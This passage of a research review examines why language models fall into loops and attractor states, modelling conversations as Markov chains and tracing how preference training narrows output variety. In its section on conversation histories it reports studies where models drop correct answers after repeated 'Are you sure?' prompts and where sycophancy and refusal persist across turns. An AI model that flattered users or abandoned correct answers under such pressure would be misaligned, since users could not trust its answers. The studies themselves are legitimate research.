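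The second reason is that small errors persist. In another version of the task, all five branches were equally good, but the model slightly favoured some over others, and favoured the same ones each time it returned. With greedy decoding, this slight bias made the model revisit the same dead end repeatedly. Sampling at a positive temperature raised accuracy from 44% to about 99%.

Sampling is less effective against the first problem. At a temperature of 1, the model in the maze still averaged 67 steps, while a perfect student would take 25. Similarly, real students mostly stopped looping at high temperatures but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

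The same maze also suggests where self-reinforcement could come from, even though people almost never repeat a sentence many times in a row. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with an endless loop. This barely affected how the model started, but once it began looping, the probability of continuing rose towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed about the same. A web-scale training set could easily contain enough repetitive pages to have this effect. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) summarises consistent evidence from Li and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition.

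Pipis and colleagues also tested whether a loop depends on the model or on the text already written. They cut off the student's answer where it got stuck and had the teacher continue. On a problem about pairing letters, the teacher avoided the loop in all five attempts. On a problem about divisibility, where the student had already repeated the same mistake several times, all five of the teacher's greedy attempts fell into the student's loop. These are only two problems, but the second shows that confused earlier text can lead a model into a loop it would probably have avoided if it had started from the beginning.

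### Base and post-trained models compared

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, provide the most direct comparison. They wrote 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as long division, square roots and logical paradoxes, and tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They counted two kinds of loop separately: number loops, in which digits repeat, and statement loops, in which sentences do. Three base models have a post-trained counterpart in the results:

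| Model | Training | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | Base | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | Instruction-tuned | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-base | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |

The base models looped on 16 to 22% of problems, so preference training isn't necessary for looping. But the instruction-tuned Gemma had almost twice as many number loops as its base model and no statement loops, while both Qwen reasoning models had many more statement loops than their base models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training, because each post-trained model went through several stages of training. Gemma's difference could also be partly due to longer answers, which leave more room for a loop to develop.

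The increase in statement loops probably has more to do with learning to reason than with preference training. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, Phi-4, an ordinary chat model, barely looped, but Phi-4-reasoning, which was trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, looped in 43% of answers at temperature 0. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the rate was almost unchanged at 45%. Pipis and colleagues point out that written reasoning is full of restating and backtracking, which are easy to imitate and lead back to an earlier point. In this case, the imitation stage seems to have caused the increase in looping.

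Vera Zúñiga tested 17 models with a program that gave each model two random tokens, took the most likely next token, and repeated this with the latest two tokens each time. In eight models, a large share of the starting pairs led to a single token that then repeated forever, often a line break. This is a fixed point reached from many starting points, though in a very artificial setting. In a companion experiment, instruction tuning made a model much better at following instructions but didn't change which type of pattern it showed. Adding nine tokens of context did change the type. The fixed points also mostly vanished when the program kept 16 tokens instead of two, so they can't explain what happens in conversations with thousands of tokens of history.

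### From repeated words to repeated themes

The end states in self-play repeat at different levels. Some conversations repeat exact text, such as a single emoji. Others repeat a structure in new words, as in Olmo's farewells or when models paraphrase a text back and forth. Others keep returning to a theme without repeating the words or the structure, as when copies of GPT-5.2 drifted back to designing systems.

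Self-reinforcement and induction heads explain exact repetition well. They may also explain some repeated structure, since *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that the heads do more than copy literally. If so, a model could match a farewell to earlier ones and produce another of the same type. The evidence that they explain repeated structure is weaker, because Xu and colleagues measured only exact copies.

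Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models repeat ideas before they repeat words. They grouped the sentences in a model's reasoning by the model's internal activity and tracked which group came next. The sequence of groups began to cycle while the sentences were still different, and the text began to repeat word for word only later. They call this a "semantic attractor". But they worked backward from answers that had ended in a loop, so the analysis doesn't show how often a model keeps returning to an idea for a while and then moves on.

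Copying is a weaker explanation for recurring themes than for repeated wording. The words already in a conversation make related words more likely, which could keep it on a subject, but this would work equally well for any subject. Copying therefore can't explain why two instances of Claude Opus 4 kept arriving at spiritual bliss from different openings. Some stage of training must have biased the model towards that theme.

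Exact repetition can make it easier for a model to return to its earlier subject. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps, inserted a long block of other text partway through, and used embeddings to check where each run ended. When the block contained varied passages, 74 to 79% of runs left their original region and were still outside it at the end. When the block was one passage repeated, only 54 to 58% did. Copying alone does not seem to determine where a run goes, since the repeated passage should then have displaced more runs. Kaplanski suggests that obvious repetition gives the model a clearer signal to recover from.

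## Can a conversation be modelled as a Markov chain?

The toy equation for spiritual tone always gives the same result from the same starting value. Real conversations can start the same way and end differently, because the program draws each token at random, so a model of where they end has to use probabilities. The usual choice is a Markov chain, which is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the states before it.

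### Task, Thanks and Farewell

Suppose that each turn of a self-play conversation is in one of three states. In Task the copies work on something, in Thanks they compliment each other, and in Farewell they say goodbye. The transition matrix gives the probability of going from each state (the rows, in that order) to each state (the columns):

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.10 & 0 \\ 0.20 & 0.60 & 0.20 \\ 0 & 0.02 & 0.98 \end{pmatrix}$$

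In an example with invented numbers, a task turn is followed by thanks 10% of the time and by more work otherwise. Thanks is followed by a return to the task 20% of the time, a farewell 20% of the time, and more thanks otherwise. A farewell is followed by thanks only 2% of the time and by another farewell otherwise, so a series of farewells lasts 50 turns on average.

A recurrent class is a set of states that a process never leaves once it enters, and it keeps returning to every state in the set. The three states here form a single recurrent class because even a farewell eventually leads back to the task. If Farewell never led anywhere else, it would be a recurrent class by itself, and the other two states would be transient.

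The stationary distribution is the long-run share of turns spent in each state. A very long conversation must move from Task to Thanks about as often as from Thanks to Task, and the same holds for Thanks and Farewell. So 0.10 times the share of Task equals 0.20 times the share of Thanks, which equals 0.02 times the share of Farewell. That gives 15% for Task, 8% for Thanks and 77% for Farewell, whatever state the conversation started in.

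The mixing time is the number of steps it takes, from any starting state, for the probabilities to come within a chosen distance of these long-run shares. If a conversation starts in Task, its chance of being in Farewell comes within five percentage points of 77% after 50 turns.

We can also work out how long the first farewell takes. Let $h_T$ and $h_K$ be the average number of turns until then, starting from Task and from Thanks. A conversation in Task takes 10 turns on average to reach Thanks, so $h_T = 10 + h_K$. From Thanks, one turn passes and the conversation is then back in Task, still in Thanks, or in Farewell:

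$$h_K = 1 + 0.2\,h_T + 0.6\,h_K$$

The solution is $h_K = 15$ and $h_T = 25$. Now suppose that for a second language model, Task leads to Thanks with a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.10, and nothing else changes.

| | Task to Thanks: 0.10 | Task to Thanks: 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of Farewell | 77% | 48% |
| Average turns to first farewell | 25 | 105 |
| Runs with a farewell within 30 turns | 71% | 24% |
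| Runs in Farewell at turn 30 | 61% | 20% |

Small biases compound in such a chain because the ratios of forward to backward probability at each step multiply. In the first model, the long-run ratio of Farewell to Task is (0.10/0.20) × (0.20/0.02) = 5, while in the second it is 1. If ten steps like these separated ordinary talk from spiritual bliss, making each forward step 20% more likely would raise the long-run ratio of spiritual bliss to ordinary talk about sixfold, though no single reply would look unusual.

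The table also shows that a 30-turn test, the length that both Anthropic and the MATS survey used, can miss an end state. The second model would eventually spend almost half its time saying goodbye, but three quarters of its 30-turn runs contain no farewell. With five runs per model, as in the survey, a researcher would have about a one in four chance of seeing no farewell from the second model. They might then conclude that only the first has a farewell attractor, when the second also has one but takes longer to reach it.

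### Every language model with a finite window

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved that a language model is itself a Markov chain if the state is all the text in its context window. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens, the number of possible texts is

$$T + T^2 + \dots + T^K$$

which is finite and grows roughly as $T^K$. At each step the model adds one token. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out to make room. Each text can therefore lead to at most $T$ others, and almost every entry in the transition matrix is zero. Even so, the matrix for GPT-3 has about $10^{9632}$ entries that aren't zero. GPT-3's training data contained about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, so the model saw practically none of these transitions in training.

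Texts shorter than the window are transient states, because the text only grows until the window is full. After that, the process enters a single recurrent class with one stationary distribution, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Zekri and colleagues also showed how fast it gets there. After $n$ steps, every transition probability is within

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}$$

of its long-run value, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one text in the recurrent class to another in $K$ steps. A larger $\varepsilon$ means faster mixing.

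Temperature strongly affects how quickly the chain reaches its stationary distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones, in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is even. With two tokens and a window of three, there are only 14 states (2 + 4 + 8), so they could write down the whole transition matrix. The chain reached its stationary distribution in 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and in 300 steps at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

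The formula that converts scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, however small, so a conversation can always leave any state. A conversational attractor is therefore at most a state, or a group of states, that a conversation takes a long time to leave.

The exception is when the program removes tokens from consideration. Greedy decoding gives every token but the top one a probability of zero, and nucleus sampling does the same to the least likely tokens. A chain can then have several recurrent classes, and a loop can be impossible to leave, like the single tokens that repeated forever in Vera Zúñiga's two-token experiment.

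Zekri's result is also less useful for predicting the end of an ordinary conversation than it may seem. The bound stays at 1, and so rules out nothing, until the text is twice as long as the context window. Many 30-turn conversations never fill the window, so in this description they consist entirely of transient states. The relevant question is therefore where these conversations linger before they end.

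### How slow is slow to leave?

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied such delays in models like BERT, which fill in a blanked-out word from the text on both sides. Their program repeatedly blanked out a random token in a text and had the model draw a new one. As in Zekri's chain, any text can eventually lead to any other. But the text often stayed in the same small region for hundreds or thousands of steps before moving on. In one run, a sentence about a night train in the mountains had become a local crime headline after 10,000 steps.

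Sana and colleagues proved that a trap can hold a text for a very long time at low temperatures. Suppose that, wherever a single change would take the text out of the trap, the current token's score leads the score of any token that would do so by at least $\Delta$. The chance of leaving in one step is then at most

$$|V|\, e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\tau$ is the temperature. For example, take a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a lead of 20 points. At a temperature of 1, the text leaves at most once in about 16,000 steps. At 0.5, it leaves at most once in almost 8 trillion. At 2 the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer guarantees that the text will stay at all.

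They also identified a trap in text made up mostly of exclamation marks. They created 200 texts of 100 tokens, exactly 90 of which were exclamation marks, and calculated the expected effect of one more step. In all 200, the number of exclamation marks was more likely to rise than fall, at temperatures of both 0.5 and 1. Like a basin, the trap therefore tends to draw in text from its edge.

BERT isn't a chat model, and resampling one word in place is very different from adding a reply, so these step counts can't be converted into conversation turns. The experiment mainly shows that a process can appear stuck for as long as anyone is likely to watch, even if it can in theory escape any state.

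### Rewriting a sentence over and over

Markov chains are easier to apply when a model sees only its last output, because the state can then be a single sentence rather than a whole conversation.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase sentences 50 times in a row. They started from the opening sentences of 450 documents, including film scripts and BBC news reports. They measured settling by the first recurrence time, which is the first step at which the model repeats a sentence from earlier in the run word for word.

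Under greedy decoding, most runs soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle, and different models settled on different wordings even when they started from the same sentence. Qwen2.5-7B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and back again, so its first recurrence time was 2. Llama 3.1 8B alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins".

Sampling delayed this considerably. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 steps, depending on the collection. When Geng and colleagues extended these runs to 500 steps, 66% to 76% still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 steps, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

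They also estimated a transition matrix for each long run, fitting it to the first half and testing it on the second. Most sentences appeared too rarely to estimate their transition probabilities, so they kept only those that appeared at least five times in the run, usually about ten sentences, and combined the rest into one extra state.

The results were mixed. In a Markov chain, the average gap between visits to a state is 1 divided by its long-run share. In the invented chain, Task has a share of 2/13, so the conversation returns to it every 6.5 turns on average. The gaps that Geng and colleagues predicted this way correlated moderately well with the real ones (0.53 to 0.73 on a logarithmic scale). But the frequencies from the first half were better than the estimated stationary distribution at predicting how often each sentence would appear. They conclude that the runs hadn't reached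 a stationary state even after 500 steps.

Wang and colleagues found much stronger cycles in the 15-round paraphrasing experiment that produced the "safeguard" and "protection" sentences. One reason is that they measured similarity rather than exact repetition. Their periodicity score compares each version with the one two rounds earlier:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{d(T_1, T_3) + d(T_2, T_4) + \dots + d(T_{M-2}, T_M)}{M-2}$$

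Here $T_i$ is the version from round $i$, $M$ is the number of rounds, and $d$ is the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means every version matches the one two rounds before it. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. For comparison, a text and its direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68, which corresponds to a score of 0.32.

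A text that has stopped changing would also get a high score, since it too matches the version from two rounds earlier. Wang and colleagues therefore compared every pair of rounds. The even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did the odd-numbered ones, while neighbouring versions differed more, so the texts were really alternating. (A chain that alternates perfectly between two states has a stationary distribution of 50% each, but its probabilities never converge to that, because after any even number of steps it is certain to be back where it started.)

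The cycle isn't specific to one model, since it persisted when four models took turns. It also appeared in other tasks that can be undone. Translating back and forth scored 0.87 and polishing a text scored 0.86, but changing informal text to formal scored only 0.65.

However, keeping only the most probable of ten candidates at each round makes cycles more likely, much as greedy decoding does. If "safeguard" is the most probable replacement for "protection" and vice versa, the text will alternate between them even when other candidates are almost as likely. When Wang and colleagues chose among the ten at random instead, the cycle weakened. Together with the long runs by Geng and colleagues, this suggests that tight cycles occur mostly when rewriting is nearly deterministic. With ordinary sampling, a model may keep returning to similar wordings without repeating itself exactly.

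The instruction also matters. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) describes two loops run on an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both started from a sentence about music connecting people across cultures and generations. The first loop asked the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning, and the second to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Each loop ran for 50 steps, and at each step the model saw only its last sentence.

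Tacheny measured the similarity between the sentences' embeddings, on a scale adjusted to match human judgements. The rewriting loop contracted, with each sentence scoring above 0.8 against the one before it and similarity to the original levelling off at about 0.75. The negation loop spread out. Consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was usually below 0.2.

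The rewriting loop didn't fully preserve the meaning. By the last step, music was connecting people across "cultures and time zones", and the mention of generations was gone. The number of stable regions depended on how strictly Tacheny defined one. The same 50 sentences formed five clusters under the strictest setting, two under the middle one and one under the loosest.

Tacheny concludes that the prompt, rather than the model, determines whether a loop contracts or spreads, but an experiment with one model and one starting sentence can't establish that. The prompts were also designed to be opposites, one asking for small changes and the other for a reversal, so the difference between the loops partly shows that the model followed instructions. The result is still a useful warning for self-play, because an opening such as "You have complete freedom" is also an instruction, and another wording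 could give the same model different dynamics.

### Too many states to count

Even a simple task can have too many states for a reliable transition matrix. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another such word. Each model made 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only five valid words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13 and ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline". GPT-5 Nano found 645, which gives more than 400,000 possible transitions between words, about 20 times the number of attempts.

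Song and colleagues were testing for detailed balance, which means that moves between any two states are equally common in both directions in the long run. The invented chain has this property, which is why its shares were easy to calculate. For GPT-5 Nano, they looked at 140 sets of three words and found that going round each set was about as likely in one direction as in the other. If conversations had the same property, they couldn't keep circulating through three or more states in a fixed order. But the states in this test were single words in a puzzle, so it's unclear how far the result extends to dialogue.

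To model conversations, researchers have to group many texts into a few states. *A Computational Approach to Modeling Conversational Systems* (2025) does this automatically. It groups utterances with similar embeddings, uses a language model to name the common intent of each group, and estimates the probabilities of moving between groups. Other researchers choose the states by hand.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, used a Markov chain with two states, correct and incorrect. They asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeated a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" nine times. If, at each follow-up, a correct answer becomes wrong with probability $p$ and a wrong answer becomes correct with probability $q$, the long-run accuracy is $q/(p+q)$. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics questions with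 "Are you sure?", accuracy started at 41.4%, and the predicted long-run accuracy was 25.8%.

However, accuracy never fell below 36.4% in the ten turns that He and colleagues observed. The chain often matched those turns quite well. With "Think again" instead, for example, it was off by less than four percentage points at turn 10. But the long-run figure of 25.8% assumes that the probabilities stay the same after the tenth turn. If the model changes its answers less often over time, accuracy may never get near that figure.

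Grouping can also break the rule that only the current state matters. Suppose a researcher merges Task and Thanks into one state called Not Farewell. In the long run, a third of these turns are Thanks, so the chance of moving to Farewell appears to be a third of the 0.20 chance from Thanks, or about 0.067. The merged chain gives the correct long-run share of Farewell, 77%. But it predicts that the first farewell comes after 15 turns on average, while a conversation that starts in Task takes 25. The merged state doesn't show whether the copies are working or already thanking each other, and earlier turns help to determine which.

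Real conversations show a similar dependence on earlier turns. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) generated 20-turn conversations and recorded whether each reply contained a refusal, a factual error or sycophancy (going along with the user). For each behaviour, it added the probability that the behaviour continues after a reply that shows it to the probability that it stays absent after a reply that doesn't. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference, and higher if behaviour tends to persist. It averaged 1.31 across the paper's datasets. Refusal was the most persistent, at almost 1.6, while factual errors scored about 1.1.

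Some of that persistence probably comes from the order of the questions. Simhi, Barez and colleagues arranged them so that each resembled the one before, and a model that refuses one dangerous request is likely to refuse a similar one regardless of its earlier replies. In another test, on a Llama model, they held the question fixed and varied whether the previous reply was a refusal. The sums for the two refusal datasets were then only about 1.17 and 1.05. That test used a smaller selection of questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but history seems to matter less than the main figures suggest.

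They also checked whether the last turn was enough to predict the next. That turn had by far the most influence, but behaviour two and three turns back still made a difference. One remedy is to define the state as the last two or three turns together, but this quickly requires more data, because three kinds of turn make 9 possible pairs and 27 possible triples.

### Growing histories and changing prompts

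The same remedy fails for a conversation that keeps its whole history. Including everything so far in the state satisfies the Markov property, but no state ever occurs twice, so the transition probabilities can't be estimated. If the state includes only the last turn, those probabilities may change as the history grows. Because repetition reinforces itself, the tenth thank-you in a row is probably more likely than the first to lead to another, but the invented chain gives both the same 60% probability.

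Adding history can even change the kind of attractor. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and asked for a paraphrase that differed from both, the two-step cycle became a three-step one. The new rule should have this effect, because the most recent version the model can still repeat is the one from three rounds earlier.

Limiting the history makes a Markov chain a more realistic model. In some of his loops, Kaplanski kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so anything older had no direct effect on the next step. Song and colleagues similarly argue that an agent running for longer than its context window allows has to condense its past into a summary or a set of files, which can serve as the state. This state is still complicated. For a second agent, which searched for mathematical formulas, Song and colleagues recorded about 50,000 transitions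 among 7,484 states, or fewer than seven per state.

Changing prompts cause a different problem, because each prompt has its own transition matrix. Geng and colleagues point out that if two prompts strictly alternate, adding the current prompt to the state makes the process an ordinary Markov chain again. In their experiments, alternating prompts produced more distinct sentences than a single prompt, but some sentences still recurred. A person's messages don't follow such a schedule, so a chain fitted to self-play can't be expected to predict a conversation with a user.

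A simple chain can still work for many conversations together, even when each one keeps its full history. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing views on a question and let them debate for ten rounds. They used three open models and five sets of questions, and recorded only whether the copies agreed at each round. Let $a$ be the probability that agreement breaks down in the next round, and $b$ the probability that disagreement turns into agreement. Since every conversation they analysed started in disagreement, the chain predicts that the share in agreement after $t$ rounds is

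$$p(t) = \frac{b}{a+b}\left(1 - (1-a-b)^t\right)$$

For example, if $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.15, half of the conversations should be in agreement after five rounds, and the share should level off at 75%. Predictions for real conversations were off by 7.1 percentage points on average. Using the last two rounds instead of one reduced the error only slightly, to 6.3 points. Assuming the same level of agreement in every round gave an error of 12.2 points.

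The probabilities in this chain reflect differences between the questions, some of which presumably led to agreement much more easily than others. They don't reflect randomness in the models, which used greedy decoding, so repeating a debate should give practically the same result. The chain can therefore estimate how many debates will have reached agreement by round eight, but it gives every debate the same probability of doing so.

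## How much variety does preference training remove?

Training sets the probabilities in a conversation's Markov chain. If preference training makes a model's replies more alike, a conversation has fewer directions to go in and might settle sooner. Researchers call this narrowing diversity loss or mode collapse, and they have measured it many times, though almost always in single answers to a prompt.

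In a typical example from *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In each of the three stories they print, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and there is a man called Liam. Simpler requests also produce little variety. According to *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and four cities make up 75% of Gemma-3's answers when it is asked to name a city.

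These examples don't show which stage of training is responsible. A mathematical reason to suspect preference training is that its objective often has a very narrow optimum.

### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

Written out for a single prompt, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the reference model that training starts from, the objective shared by RLHF and DPO is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

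To find the best possible $\pi$, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\pi^*(y) - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference terms cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

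$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. A perfectly trained model therefore gives each answer its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reward of the first is higher by 1. With $\beta$ at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^4$, or about 55:

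| β | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.25 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-reward answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* therefore argues that plain reward maximisation is a flawed objective for language models.

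Researchers disagree about whether the penalty solves this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. That is true, but an answer can still be too unlikely to appear in a small sample. With $\beta$ at 0.25, there is an 82% chance that the second answer doesn't appear in 16 samples from the model.

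### Why the optimum is so often a single answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that diversity loss is often what the objective specifies, rather than a sign that training went wrong. They compare the probabilities of two answers at the optimum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

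The exponential magnifies small differences in reward. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with $\beta$ at 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward one ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. A reward model will rarely give two jokes exactly the same score, even if most people find them equally funny.

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the original ratio stays the same for any $\beta$. This is common in RLVR, where every correct answer gets the same reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 50% of the time and by another 1% of the time. Training can eliminate the wrong answers, but the optimal policy still uses the first method 50 times as often as the second.

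When the less common answer is better, $\beta$ determines which answer is more likely. If the second answer in the example with 60% and 40% had the higher reward instead, the two would be equally likely with $\beta$ at about 2.5, and the second would have a probability of 97% with $\beta$ at 0.25. A developer can therefore keep both answers only by choosing $\beta$ within a fairly narrow range, and that range differs between pairs of answers.

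GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random. The reward was 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one run ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

The formula doesn't fully explain that result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio, so a model that started at 70% and 30% should have stayed there. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapses to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, which applies when rewards are pass-or-fail. The ideal model would drop the invalid answers and keep the original ratios among the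 valid ones, but a real network may not be able to represent that distribution exactly. With a small $\beta$, training then favours models that give a few safe answers almost every time.

Real training can also remove much less variety than the formula suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small Qwen model on ordinary chat prompts, using a reward model. The starting model averaged 4.01 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, and the models trained with two standard reinforcement learning methods averaged 3.96 and 3.88, differences well within the margin of error. The answers' embeddings became somewhat more similar, but their wording became more varied. Training usually stops long before it reaches the optimum, so the formula shows the direction of the pressure on variety better than its size.

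The proposed remedy changes the reward by giving rarer good answers a bonus that exactly offsets their lower starting probability, so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often, and the chat model's count of distinct answers rose to as much as 4.62.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

The formula takes the rewards as given. Zhang and colleagues ask where they come from, and argue that human raters favour typical text even when it isn't better. This would fit findings in psychology that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

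$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The probability under a base model serves as the measure of how typical a text is. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each, and only the power changes their relative probabilities. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31% if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, because the ratio between them is squared, and to 88% and 12% if $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$. The bias therefore matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

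To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt and having equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

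This is good evidence that raters give more typical answers higher scores, but weaker evidence that the raters are biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

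Zhang and colleagues also measured variety at each stage of training for Tulu 3, an openly documented model with 70 billion parameters. They had each checkpoint continue poems, and scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity between the embeddings of its continuations. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

More than half the base model's variety disappeared before preference training began. DPO then removed about half of what was left. Typicality bias could explain the loss from DPO but not the loss from SFT, because SFT involves no comparisons between answers.

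Much of the lost variety came back with a different prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with a probability for each, the final score was about 30%. With this prompt, the stories that began "Without a goodbye" included one about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia and one about the last star going out. At least in this case, the model could still write other stories, and training had mainly changed what it does by default.

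### Early comparisons

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after SFT with models after RLHF. The RLHF models coped better with inputs unlike their training data, but their outputs were less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out that this loss of variety depended on the task. RLHF made summaries more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts, but Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference for instruction following. Similarity across prompts is particularly relevant to attractors because it means that different starting points lead to similar text.

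*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama-2 and used "attractor" for clusters of answers. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) similarly uses "attractor states" for the dominant kinds of output that a model converges on. This is a looser use of the term, since separate answers can't show whether a model returns to a state after a disturbance.

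Later studies reached different conclusions about which training stage reduces variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguished variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, each produced answers that all meant the same thing. These studies used different models and training data, so it was hard to tell whether the training methods or the data explained the different results.

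### Thirteen Olmo 3 checkpoints

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tried to separate the effects of training method and data. They used 13 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. Two lines, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR, but with different data.

The Think models were trained in SFT on about 2.3 million examples of written reasoning, all produced by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models started from the Think SFT checkpoint and were then trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without written reasoning. Six other models, called RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

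Karouzos and colleagues tested every checkpoint on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any written reasoning before comparing them. Their main measure was the average distance between the embeddings of the answers. They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers the 16 contain.

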